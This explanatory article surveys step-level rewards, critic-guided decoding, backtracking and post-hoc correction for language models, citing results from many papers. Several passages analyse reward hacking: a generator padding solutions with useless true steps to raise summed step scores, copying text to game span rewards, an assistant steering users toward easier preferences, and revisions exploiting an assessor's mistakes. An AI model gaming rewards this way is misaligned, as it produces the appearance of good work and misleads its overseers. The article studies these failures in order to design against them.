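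*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another explanation for DeepSeek's choice. It argues that models learn to correct themselves under final-answer rewards, and step rewards would prevent this by controlling the reasoning too closely. This is plausible for scorers that reject everything after the first mistake, since Yang and colleagues found that such scorers mark down successful self-corrections. A step scorer that rewards corrections might not have this effect. The guide also limits its argument to checkable tasks and says outcome rewards alone may not be enough for creative writing.

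### How a generator can exploit step scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the process reward for a solution as the sum of its step rewards and warns that a badly specified process reward is easier to hack than an outcome reward. Because the rewards are summed, a generator could raise its total by adding true but useless steps. In the cosine problem, it could follow step 2 with lines such as "208 = 200 + 8", which would each earn a reward without bringing the answer closer.

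Averaging the step scores doesn't remove the problem. A four-step solution with one wrong step has 75% of its steps right, and adding four true but pointless lines raises that to 87.5% without fixing the mistake. The minimum step score would not change, and the product of the scores would fall slightly with each extra line that scored below 1. But using the product also rewards a generator for leaving out steps, including ones a reader needs.

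Scoring only correctness also rewards caution. A generator can avoid mistakes by restating the problem instead of trying a promising substitution that might introduce an error. Uesato and colleagues' rule against dead ends doesn't prevent this, because a solution never has to undo a harmless restatement.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty if the model's solution had more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. If the reference had four steps, the model could therefore add two more without a penalty.

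The process reward gave 63.7% accuracy on 1,319 test questions, compared with 53.8% for the outcome reward. That gap is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. But the result is for a very small model, and the process reward needed a worked solution for every training problem, while the outcome reward needed only the answer.

The effect on the quality of the reasoning is less clear. According to the abstract, the process reward produced more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length, but the detailed results show the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the reasoning was valid with the process reward, 40% with the outcome reward and 56% before training. Solutions were about 6.5 steps longer than the reference with the process reward and 3.6 with the outcome reward. An incentive to add steps would lengthen solutions in this way. The difference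 in validity between the two rewards is only eight questions and could be chance.

A reward weighted 90% on process and 10% on outcome gave 61.1% accuracy. On the same 45 questions, it gave 60% valid reasoning and only 3.5 extra steps. Reversing the weights gave 49.3% accuracy, lower than the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but variation between training runs could also explain part of the irregular pattern, so the results don't identify a best mixture.

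Span-level rewards can be exploited in similar ways. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward and kept those for factuality and completeness, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the generator copied large amounts of text from the passages. When they removed the factuality reward, the generator's answers were more direct but contained many invented facts. Each reward limited how far the generator could exploit the others, and the team had to choose the rewards' weights by hand.

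Uesato and colleagues illustrate a weakness of outcome rewards with a hypothetical assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators judge each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so the assistant has no incentive to steer. Their arithmetic experiments couldn't test this argument, which also relies on evaluators who can recognise a good action without seeing its result.

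### When finer labels have helped, and what they cost

Finer labels have helped most clearly when developers had enough of them to train a critic to choose among solutions to hard maths problems, and when developers wanted to reduce specific faults in prose. Final-answer rewards have often been good enough for generators that solve problems with checkable answers, unless the reasoning also has to be sound. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

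Process feedback requires more expertise from evaluators than outcome feedback does. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can reward a layout for low power use and small area even if nobody understands why it works. An evaluator would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each design decision.

How much more local labels cost depends on what they replace. When a mathematics problem has an answer key, human step labels are expensive compared with an automatic check, which is nearly free. Uesato and colleagues also discarded about 20% of their step labels because the annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

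Choosing carefully which solutions to label reduces the number of labels needed. In a simulation with model-generated labels, Lightman and colleagues estimated that focusing on convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. When they repeatedly retrained the model that selected the solutions, the process became unstable and brought no further gain.

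For prose, the alternative to marking faults is usually another human judgement. Wu and colleagues found that marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers with one another, and they paid $1.65 per question for either task. Writing a reference answer took about 15 minutes. At six minutes and $1.65 each, marking the 2,800 examples behind their reward models would take about 280 hours and cost about $4,600.

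Local rewards also require more computation. The three reward models for question answering added only about 1% to training time, but the toxicity experiment needed a classifier call for every sentence instead of one for the whole text. Ping and colleagues avoided new human labels by having a 70-billion-parameter model score every candidate section on seven criteria, so the quality of their step labels depends on how well that model judges an unfinished draft.

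## Checking each step while the text is being generated

In feedback-guided decoding, as Pan and colleagues describe it, the critic scores several candidates for each next step, and the system continues from the best one or few. If no candidate is good enough, some versions backtrack by discarding one or more earlier steps and trying again from there.

In the cosine problem, the candidates for step 3 might include the false cos 208° = cos(−28°) and the true cos 208° = cos 152°, which follows from cos θ = cos(360° − θ). If the critic ranks the true one higher, the right answer, 152, follows directly.

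### Three versions from 2023

The simplest version keeps one candidate at each step and never goes back. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, built one because a generator can give a wrong next step a higher probability than the right one. Their critic, a small model trained on pairs of right and wrong next steps, gives each candidate s a score D(s). The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

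(1 − β) · log p(s) + β · D(s)

where p(s) is the generator's own probability for the step and β sets the critic's influence.

On GSM8K's school math problems, this raised the accuracy of a small FLAN-T5 model from 26.9% to 34.3%. With β set to 0, accuracy was 27.5%, so nearly all the gain came from the critic rather than from sampling more candidates. With LLaMA-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 16.2%, but a majority vote over 20 ordinary solutions did better, at 20.7%. Voting over guided solutions reached 30.9%, so step-by-step guidance and voting worked best together.

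Keeping one candidate leaves no way to recover if the critic chooses badly. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, keep k partial solutions instead. The generator proposes n next steps for each, and the system draws k of the nk results at random, favouring those with high scores. The critic is the same model under a different prompt, which asks whether the latest step is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. Its probability for A is the confidence C. The score of a partial solution is the product, over its steps, of

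P^λ · C^(1−λ)

where P is the generator's probability for the step and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.5, a step with P = 0.6 and C = 0.3 scores 0.42, while a less likely step with P = 0.2 and C = 0.95 scores 0.44. The critic's confidence can therefore outweigh the generator's preference.

With OpenAI's Codex as the model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.2% for a single solution. But it used about 27,700 tokens per problem, while a majority vote over ordinary solutions reached 80.4% with about 7,400. The 27,700 tokens include text the critic only read, which takes less compute than generating text. A leaner setup with Llama-2 did better than voting, reaching 46.1% with 12,600 tokens against 41.8% with 13,900. On commonsense questions, the leaner setup was less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

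*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats partial solutions as branches of a tree, which allows a system to go back to an earlier step. Breadth-first search keeps the *b* best partial solutions at each depth. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until the critic judges it hopeless, then returns to the previous fork and tries another branch.

One test in "Tree of Thoughts" is the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. After each operation, GPT-4 judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out a whole solution at once. A breadth-first search using its judgments solved 45% when it kept one partial solution at each step and 74% when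 it kept five. Choosing perfectly among 100 complete attempts per game would have solved only 49%.

About 60% of the ordinary attempts could no longer succeed after the first operation, which explains much of the advantage. The game also suits the method unusually well, because it has only three steps and quick arithmetic exposes many dead ends. In 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still divides tree search into generator, evaluator and search.

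### Why an early mistake can do lasting damage

A model builds on what it has already written, so one mistake can lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

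Overall, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false justifications when these were presented separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own. The correct answer was "no" for every claim, so a tendency to answer "no" could also have raised the figures.

Both models answered yes or no before giving any reasoning over 95% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues prompted them to reason first, the errors disappeared on one of the three question sets and fell to 30% or less on the others. Much of the problem therefore came from answering before reasoning. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved claims that it could separately identify as false. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to false premises in the text, which strengthen the model's association with further false output.

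Newer reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, which should limit the damage from early errors, but a faulty opening can still lower their accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models 53 competition problems, each with a faulty opening inserted as if the model had written it. With these openings, which averaged 1,355 tokens, accuracy typically fell by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, but the most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected.

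The largest drop is about six of the 53 problems. The team had also removed openings from which either of two smaller models recovered, so the remaining errors are probably harder to recover from than typical ones.

A harsher test used a correct conclusion as the opening, but with its answer changed by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy was 28.5% with these openings, compared with 94.8% when the opening contained the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. These openings were nearly complete solutions, so the test mostly shows how readily small models accept a wrong answer when the solution looks finished.

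### What early checking saves in a 20-step output

Take the earlier example of an output with n = 20 steps, each wrong with probability p = 0.05, and suppose that only a fully correct output will do. With a perfect critic, the average number of steps the generator has to write depends on when the critic intervenes:

- **Writing whole outputs until one passes.** Each output passes with probability (1 − p)^n, or about 0.36. The average is n/(1 − p)^n ≈ 55.8 steps.
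- **Finishing the draft, then regenerating from the first error.** At each position, the generator makes p/(1 − p) ≈ 0.053 wrong attempts on average before a right one. A wrong attempt at position k means writing n − k + 1 steps again. Adding this up over all positions gives n + (p/(1 − p)) · n(n + 1)/2 ≈ 31.1 steps.
- **Checking each step as it appears.** A wrong attempt costs only one extra step, so the average is n/(1 − p) ≈ 21.1 steps, plus as many checks.

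The differences grow with length. For 100 steps, the averages are about 16,900, 366 and 105.

The gap between 31.1 and 21.1 comes entirely from throwing away the text after an error. If the later steps didn't depend on the faulty one, a reviser could replace just that step in the finished draft, and the average would again be 21.1. Early checking therefore saves writing only to the extent that later steps depend on faulty ones.

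Checks also take compute. If a program can judge complete outputs with negligible compute, as when it compares final answers, checking each step uses less compute overall only if one check takes less than about 1.65 times as much as writing a step. Regenerating from the first error doesn't avoid the compute spent on checks, because a critic that reads the drafts step by step also has to make about 21 of them.

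Real critics are imperfect. Suppose the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the critic misses half of all errors and rejects 5% of correct steps. A new step is then right and accepted with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and wrong but accepted with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so an accepted step is right 0.9025/0.9275 ≈ 97.3% of the time. Over 20 steps, this raises the share of fully correct outputs from 36% to about 58%, and the model has to generate an average of 20/0.9275 ≈ 21.6 steps.

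The same critic can judge the same steps in a finished draft:

| When the step critic intervenes | Steps written, perfect critic | Steps written, imperfect critic | Fully correct outputs, imperfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each whole output, starting again if it rejects any step | 55.8 | 90.1 | 58% |
| After the draft, regenerating from the first rejected step | 31.1 | 36.4 | 58% |
| After each step | 21.1 | 21.6 | 58% |

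In this model, checking earlier reduces the computation needed to produce an output but doesn't make the output more accurate. Accuracy depends on the critic, especially on how many errors it misses. If the critic caught 90% of errors instead of half, the share of fully correct outputs would rise from 58% to about 90%. Eliminating its false alarms instead would raise the share only to 59%, because a false alarm just leads to another attempt.

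These results assume that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent of one another, that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, and that the critic's mistakes are also independent.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose the generator gets one difficult step wrong 90% of the time. With a perfect critic, checking each step still takes only 30 steps on average, while resampling whole outputs takes about 530. With the imperfect critic, however, the accepted version of the difficult step is right only 17% of the time, because wrong attempts far outnumber right ones and the critic accepts some of them. If the generator repeats the same mistake every time, resampling doesn't help, however good the critic is.

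### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work uses early checks mainly to save computation. Liao and colleagues had a model write 64 solution openings of 512 tokens each and scored them with a process reward model. The model completed only the 16 best, and a vote among those solutions decided the answer. Averaged over four maths and science benchmarks, each of the four models tested was about as accurate as with a vote over 64 complete solutions, but used only 28–29% of the tokens.

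Completing any 16 of the 64 solutions would save about as much, so the benefit of using a critic depends on whether it chooses good ones. The evidence that it does is reasonably favourable. In a follow-up with one model, judging openings of more than 512 tokens gave better accuracy than ordinary sampling, but judging only 256 tokens gave worse results. A reward model for complete outputs worked about as well here as one for individual steps.

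*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) addresses repeated mistakes. The system, developed at the University of British Columbia, works on one unit at a time, by default a sentence. A critic checks roughly the quarter of units where the generator is most uncertain. If the critic rejects a unit, the system discards it, adds the critic's comment to the prompt, lowers the probability of the words in the rejected version, and generates a new one. If the new version also fails, the system goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

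With Qwen3-14B as both generator and critic, accuracy rose on all four of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No correction | With correction during generation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 18.8% | 26.7% |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48.0% | 55.6% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten percentage points is three problems. The critic's comments and the lowered probabilities both helped. On AIME 2024, the score was 33.3% with the comments alone and 30.3% with the lowered probabilities alone.

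In one example, the numbers read down the columns of a grid of digits with two rows and three columns must add up to 99. The generator treated these numbers as sums of single digits. The critic rejected this but suggested another wrong reading. After a second rejection, the generator calculated that three single digits can add up to at most 27 and correctly switched to two-digit numbers. A rejection can therefore help even when the accompanying advice is wrong.

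In another experiment, the system lowered a word's probability only at the exact position where it had appeared before. The generator sometimes wrote a few new words, such as "Got it!", and then repeated the rejected sentence. It could keep doing this until it ran out of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 23.3%, below the result without correction.

The quality of the critic made a large difference, as in the calculation above. A 4-billion-parameter generator scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 without correction, 16.7% with itself as the critic, and 33.3% with the 14-billion-parameter model as the critic.

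Gao and colleagues measure uncertainty as the exponential of the average of −log q over the generator's K most likely next tokens, where q is each token's probability. They describe this measure as low when one token dominates, but with their default K = 5, the printed formula gives about 40 when one token has a probability of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, and only 5 when all five have 0.2. With K = 1, the formula works as described, and accuracy was similar, so the gains probably don't depend on this error.

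Accuracy on AIME 2024 also varied with the size of the units. It was 34–37% with units of one to four sentences, but 26.7% with units of 64 or 128 sentences, the same as without correction. This suggests that frequent checks help, but the drop may partly reflect missing feedback rather than late feedback. In the published pseudocode, checking begins only with the second unit, so a solution that fits into one long unit is never checked.

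### Catching unsupported statements in prose

Gao and colleagues suggest sentences or paragraphs as units for prose, but they tested their method on problems with checkable answers. A system can check facts in ordinary writing sentence by sentence. Pan and colleagues describe one by Varshney and colleagues that compares each new sentence with evidence from Wikipedia, corrects it if necessary, and puts the corrected version back into the text before the model writes the next one.

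*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) presents CoBa, a method that checks a summary in even smaller units, token by token. It is based on the idea that a few harmless words can leave a model with no truthful way to finish a sentence. Suppose a source describes someone who lives with a dog but doesn't mention a place. If the summary begins "I live in", the model has to invent a place. No next word has a high probability, so CoBa removes "in" and tries "with", which leads to "I live with my dog".

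CoBa uses two warning signs. The first is a next-token probability below a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the model. In annotated summaries, the average probability was about 0.2 where an unsupported passage began and 0.5–0.6 for supported text. The second sign is a word whose representation in the model is far from that of every word in the source. If all the alternatives at one position fail, CoBa goes back another token. After too many attempts, it generates the summary without backtracking, which happened in under 3% of cases at moderate thresholds.

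A separate model then scored how well each source supported its summary, on a scale where higher is better:

| News dataset | Flan-T5, no backtracking | Flan-T5, CoBa | LLaMA, no backtracking | LLaMA, CoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.701 | 0.729 |
| XSUM | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.840 | 0.884 | 0.750 | 0.759 |

The improvement was clear for Flan-T5 and small for LLaMA. An earlier method, which drafts possible continuations before choosing each token, scored lower than CoBa on Newsroom, at 0.816, and took more than ten times as long. But the summaries were limited to 200 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether backtracking works in a long report.

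CoBa checks whether the source supports the text, which doesn't establish whether the text is true. In one example, the model wrote "Scunthorpe United" where the article says only "Scunthorpe". CoBa removed "United", although it is part of the football club's real name. In another, it replaced an invented name in a summary of a film review with the director's name, which was in the source.

### What step-by-step checking can't judge, and what it slows down

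A critic that judges each step can't assess what the text has yet to cover, and it may approve ten accurate paragraphs that are in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues compared their summaries with human-written ones and found that CoBa changed the similarity little, so there is no sign that it removed large amounts of content. However, similarity is a rough measure, and it doesn't test the structure of a long text.

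Checking a plan before the writing starts is a partial remedy. In a writing task by Yao and colleagues, the generator first writes five short plans for a four-paragraph passage, and a vote selects one. A plan shows gaps and poor organisation early, when they are easy to fix. But the finished text may not follow the plan, so someone still has to read the whole text.

Step-by-step checking can also discard a sound but unusual beginning. In the calculation above, a false alarm did little harm because the generator could easily produce another correct step. But if the critic always rejects the only promising approach, the output can't succeed.

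Several of these methods make this more likely by penalizing low-probability steps. Khalifa et al. and Xie et al. both include the generator's probability in the score, so an improbable step needs a higher score from the critic than a probable one to be chosen. Keeping several candidates reduces the risk but requires generating and checking more steps.

Finally, checking each step slows generation, because the generator has to wait for each verdict. Suppose a step takes two seconds to write and one to check. With a perfect critic, a 20-step output then requires about 21 steps, including rewrites, and takes about 63 seconds. With enough hardware, a system could instead write ten drafts in parallel in 40 seconds and check them all at once. At least one draft would be fully correct 99% of the time. This approach requires writing 200 steps, but it could be faster if the critic can judge a whole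 draft quickly.

Checking fewer units can save time, but it sometimes lowers accuracy. In single runs with K = 1, Gao and colleagues increased the share of units they checked from 12.5% to 50%. On AIME 2024, running time rose from 1,693 to 6,448 seconds and accuracy stayed at 36.6%. On GPQA Diamond, running time rose from 1,987 to 4,953 seconds and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 61.6%. Backtracking also delays anyone reading along, because the system must either hold back each passage until the critic accepts it or withdraw text they have already seen.

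## Correcting the text after it is finished

Post-hoc correction lets the generator finish before a critic reads the text. The critic can then compare any part of the draft with any other, and a reviser can change several places together. A typical system works in five steps:

1. Split the draft into units, such as sentences, spans or single factual claims.
2. Check each unit against the question, a source document or search results.
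3. Write a critique of the units that fail. It may name the faulty words, explain what is wrong and suggest a repair.
4. Give the draft and the critique to a reviser, which writes a new version.
5. Decide whether to keep the new version, then stop or start another round.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a summary containing the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the date, and the checking model gave the whole claim a support probability of zero. One version of their system deleted the claim, including the supported part. Another rewrote it as "She could face 15 years in prison."

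The fifth step is necessary because a reviser can make a draft worse. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, compared three rules for it. One rule accepts every new version, and another accepts a new version only if the critic scores it higher than the old one. The third, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse version in the hope that it will lead to a better one later. It accepts with probability

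min(1, e^((s_new − s_old)/(kT)))

where s is the critic's score, k is a constant that the team set to 4, and T is a temperature that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. The critic counts 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. If the score is minus that total, a version with one extra minor error has a 73% chance of acceptance in the first round and 45% in the tenth. For one extra major error, the chance falls from 21% to 2%.

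Bilingual annotators compared the translations after five rounds. They preferred simulated annealing to the strict rule in 31% of cases and the strict rule in 22%. When the alternative was accepting everything, they preferred simulated annealing in 38% of cases and accepting everything in 24%.

### Local edits and full rewrites

A reviser can either edit only the units that failed or rewrite the whole text. Local edits leave the rest of the draft unchanged, but they can create gaps, such as a sentence beginning "This reduction" after the reviser has deleted the reduction. A full rewrite can repair flow and structure, but it may also change correct sentences. If a reviser introduces an error into 2% of the sentences it rewrites, rewriting a 100-sentence report adds two errors on average, while editing five faulty sentences adds 0.1.

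In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao et al., 2024), the critic works on one sentence at a time, but the reviser gets all the critiques at once, along with the full draft, so it can fit each change to its surroundings. The reviser is also instructed to edit as little as possible.

A fair test of a revision has to measure how many errors it removes and how much correct text it keeps. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, for example, use precision and recall at K. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Recall at K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims per answer in the dataset.

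Suppose K is 10 and an answer makes ten claims, seven of them supported. A reviser that corrects the other three scores 100% on both precision and recall at K. A reviser that deletes those three and four of the supported claims also scores 100% on precision, but its recall is 30%. Recall at K doesn't fully measure preservation either, because a reviser could replace the seven supported claims with seven different supported ones and keep the same score. Measuring preservation requires comparing the two versions claim by claim.

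### Coarse and fine feedback on the same draft

A critic that waits for a complete draft can still point out individual errors. Xu and colleagues tested how much detail a reviser needs. They trained a critic on text in which people had marked the location, type and severity of each error, then gave a PaLM 2 model different amounts of that information. The table shows results after one revision. MetricX is an automatic score for translation quality, and ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording follows a human-written reference.

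| What the reviser received | English–German translations (MetricX) | Only translations with detected errors (MetricX) | Answers to questions (ROUGE-L) | Topic summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 83.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| An instruction to improve the text | 78.9 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Whether the text had errors | 83.3 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| A quality score | 83.2 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
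| A list of errors with location, type and severity | 83.5 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The detailed list did best on every task. In a separate analysis of Chinese–English translations, giving the errors' locations added 0.7 MetricX points compared with only stating that errors existed.

The instruction to improve lowered the average score for all the German translations by more than four points but did not lower the average for those with detected errors. The loss must have come from translations without detected errors, and the published averages imply that revision lowered their score from about 84.9 to 79.4. Much of the benefit of a critic on this task came from not revising good translations.

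The critic also located errors imprecisely. On German news translations, only 28% of the characters it marked fell within errors that people had marked, and it marked 21% of the characters in those errors. Yet revisions based on its feedback scored within 0.2 to 0.3 points of revisions based on human marks. A rough location may be enough when the text is a sentence or two, because the reviser can find the error nearby. In a long report, a mark in the wrong paragraph would probably be less useful.

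People saw a smaller difference between coarse and fine feedback than the table might suggest. On German translations with detected errors, they preferred the results based on detailed feedback in 33% of cases and those based on a quality score in 27%.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested a similar idea on summaries. Their method, Detect, Critique and Refine (DCR), uses a separate model for each step. First, a small checking model called MiniCheck finds sentences that the source doesn't support. If it finds none, the summary stays as it is. Otherwise, a critic model identifies the faulty span in each sentence, explains the error and suggests a fix, and a third model makes the repairs.

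The team compared DCR with three simpler procedures on 267 short summaries. GPT-4 rated each summary before and after revision, and the table gives the share that improved:

| Procedure | Fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise on a general instruction | 11% | 13% |
| Critique every sentence, then revise | 1% | 25% |
| Detect errors, then revise without a critique | 9% | 19% |
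| Detect, critique and revise (DCR) | 17% | 21% |

At most 2% of summaries got worse under any procedure. DCR helped the small model most, while GPT-4 did about as well without a separate detector. Comparing the models' critiques with human explanations of the errors suggests why. When the small model had to judge every sentence itself, it reported no error for 99% of the sentences that people had faulted. When MiniCheck chose the sentences, the small model's critique matched the human explanation 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched 76% of the explanations on its own but only 61% with MiniCheck, probably because MiniCheck missed errors that GPT-4 would have found.

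The content of the critique mattered too. Wadhwa and colleagues trained one critic only to locate an error and another to also explain it and propose a repair. The fuller critique raised the share of summaries that improved from 13% to 16% for the short ones and from 8% to 18% for a set of longer ones.

### Feedback on what an answer leaves out

These methods mostly address errors in what a text says, but Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, found that omissions were often the larger problem. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, contains 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question has a popular human answer and one from GPT-4. Experts in seven fields marked about 1,800 spans with five types of fault: a false assumption in the question, a factual error, irrelevant material, missing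 information, or an unhelpful example or link.

Both human and GPT-4 answers scored well on facts and relevance but poorly on completeness and references. One person used a rock band's logo to explain the difference between copyright and trademarks, and the expert objected that copyright covers far more than music and lyrics. This omission can be located in the text, unlike a topic that an answer never mentions, because the answer already discusses what copyright protects and could do so more fully.

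Sachdeva and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to find sentences with incomplete information, explain what is missing and give a confidence score. In their method, Error-Informed Refinement, a reviser uses this feedback to expand the answer. The method reduced errors in answers from several models, and people preferred the revised answers to the baseline ones 84% of the time.

That preference is a judgement of the whole answer, so it has the weaknesses of such judgements. When the experts compared the original human and GPT-4 answers, their agreement about which was better averaged 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. Readers may also favour a longer answer because it looks thorough. Filling a gap adds new claims, which a system then has to check for accuracy.

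### FactCorrector

FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues introduced in January 2026, looks up evidence for each claim in a finished answer. It builds a network that links claims to passages of evidence, and passages to one another. Every claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, while a passage from a reliable source starts at 99%. A language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and the system combines these estimates into a new probability for the claim. The system labels the claim false if that probability is below 50%, and unverified if it is exactly 50%.

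FactCorrector gives its reviser every passage linked to each false claim, including passages found while checking other claims. RAC, an earlier method, corrects each claim using only the documents retrieved for that claim. FactCorrector keeps a revision only if precision rises, and stops when precision reaches a set threshold or no longer improves.

The team tested it on 200 questions from a new dataset, VELI5, in which half the answers come from Reddit and a model deliberately wrote factual errors into the other half. They also gave the correctors 100 true claims that needed no correction, each with both supporting and conflicting evidence, and had another model judge whether the meaning survived. The following averages over the same three language models, calculated from the published results, put the two tests together:

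| Correction method | Claims supported after correction (VELI5) | True claims that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – |
| Model's own knowledge, no search | 93% | 21% |
| Search results for the question only | 91% | 10% |
| CRITIC (repeated search and revision) | 88% | 31% |
| RAC | 88% | 79% |
| FactCorrector | 94% | 75% |

Asking a model to correct the answer from memory nearly matched FactCorrector's precision with much less computation, but it changed the meaning of about four in five true claims. These changes aren't necessarily errors, since the model may have added detail, but a user who wanted a correction would get a different text. FactCorrector and RAC preserved the meaning of far more true claims, though they still changed a fifth to a quarter of them.

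The precision figures should also be read cautiously because the assessor that measures success also supplies the critic and decides which revisions to accept. A revision that exploits the assessor's mistakes would pass all three checks. On 200 history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better, rival correctors lowered average precision in 12 of 16 method-model combinations. FactCorrector never did, but its acceptance rule nearly guarantees that result.

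A small human study provides more independent evidence, covering 30 answers with an average of 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims. It preserved 60.9% of the correct ones and lost 27.7%. This works out to about 1.6 errors corrected and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors were and how much the reader needed the lost material.

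The method also requires much more computation for long texts because it compares each claim with all the retrieved passages. If each claim adds three new passages, 10 claims require about 300 comparisons and 100 claims require about 30,000.

### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

FactCorrector brings in evidence that the generator didn't have. Many early systems had a model criticise and revise its own answer without new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction and found that it made reasoning worse (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023).

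They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. They also repeated an arrangement from earlier studies in which an answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was right:

| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
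| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When an answer key was used so that only wrong answers were sent back for revision, a model could fix wrong answers but never lose right ones. On multiple-choice questions, being told to try again also rules out one option. Without the key, models changed more arithmetic answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Other review prompts changed how much accuracy fell, but none raised it.

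As with backtracking, revision is less likely to help when most answers are already right. If a share a of the first answers are right, and revision fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones, accuracy rises only if

f(1 − a) > b · a

GPT-4 already answers 95.5% of questions correctly, so a reviser that fixes half the wrong answers improves accuracy only if it makes fewer than 2.4% of the right ones wrong. The reviser must therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which Huang and colleagues identify as the main weakness.

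Huang and colleagues had two further objections to earlier claims of success. First, debate between copies of a model was less accurate than a simple majority vote over the same number of responses. Three copies debating arithmetic problems, writing nine responses in all, reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. Second, an earlier study of a constrained writing task had left instructions out of the initial prompt that later appeared in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

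In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found no convincing case of prompting alone improving a model's best first answer on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after fine-tuning on a large amount of correction data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can split the response into parts and check them separately. Like Huang and colleagues, they identify producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

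This objection applies less to most of the systems described above, because they use trained critics, source documents or search. It does apply to the common practice of asking a chatbot to check its own report and getting back a confidently worded new version.

### What reasoning models have changed

Models now often notice and repair mistakes before they finish their first answer. *DeepSeek-R1* and similar projects encouraged this by training on final answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without such training can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning. Other projects train correction directly, such as SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its answers over several turns (cited in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, 2026).

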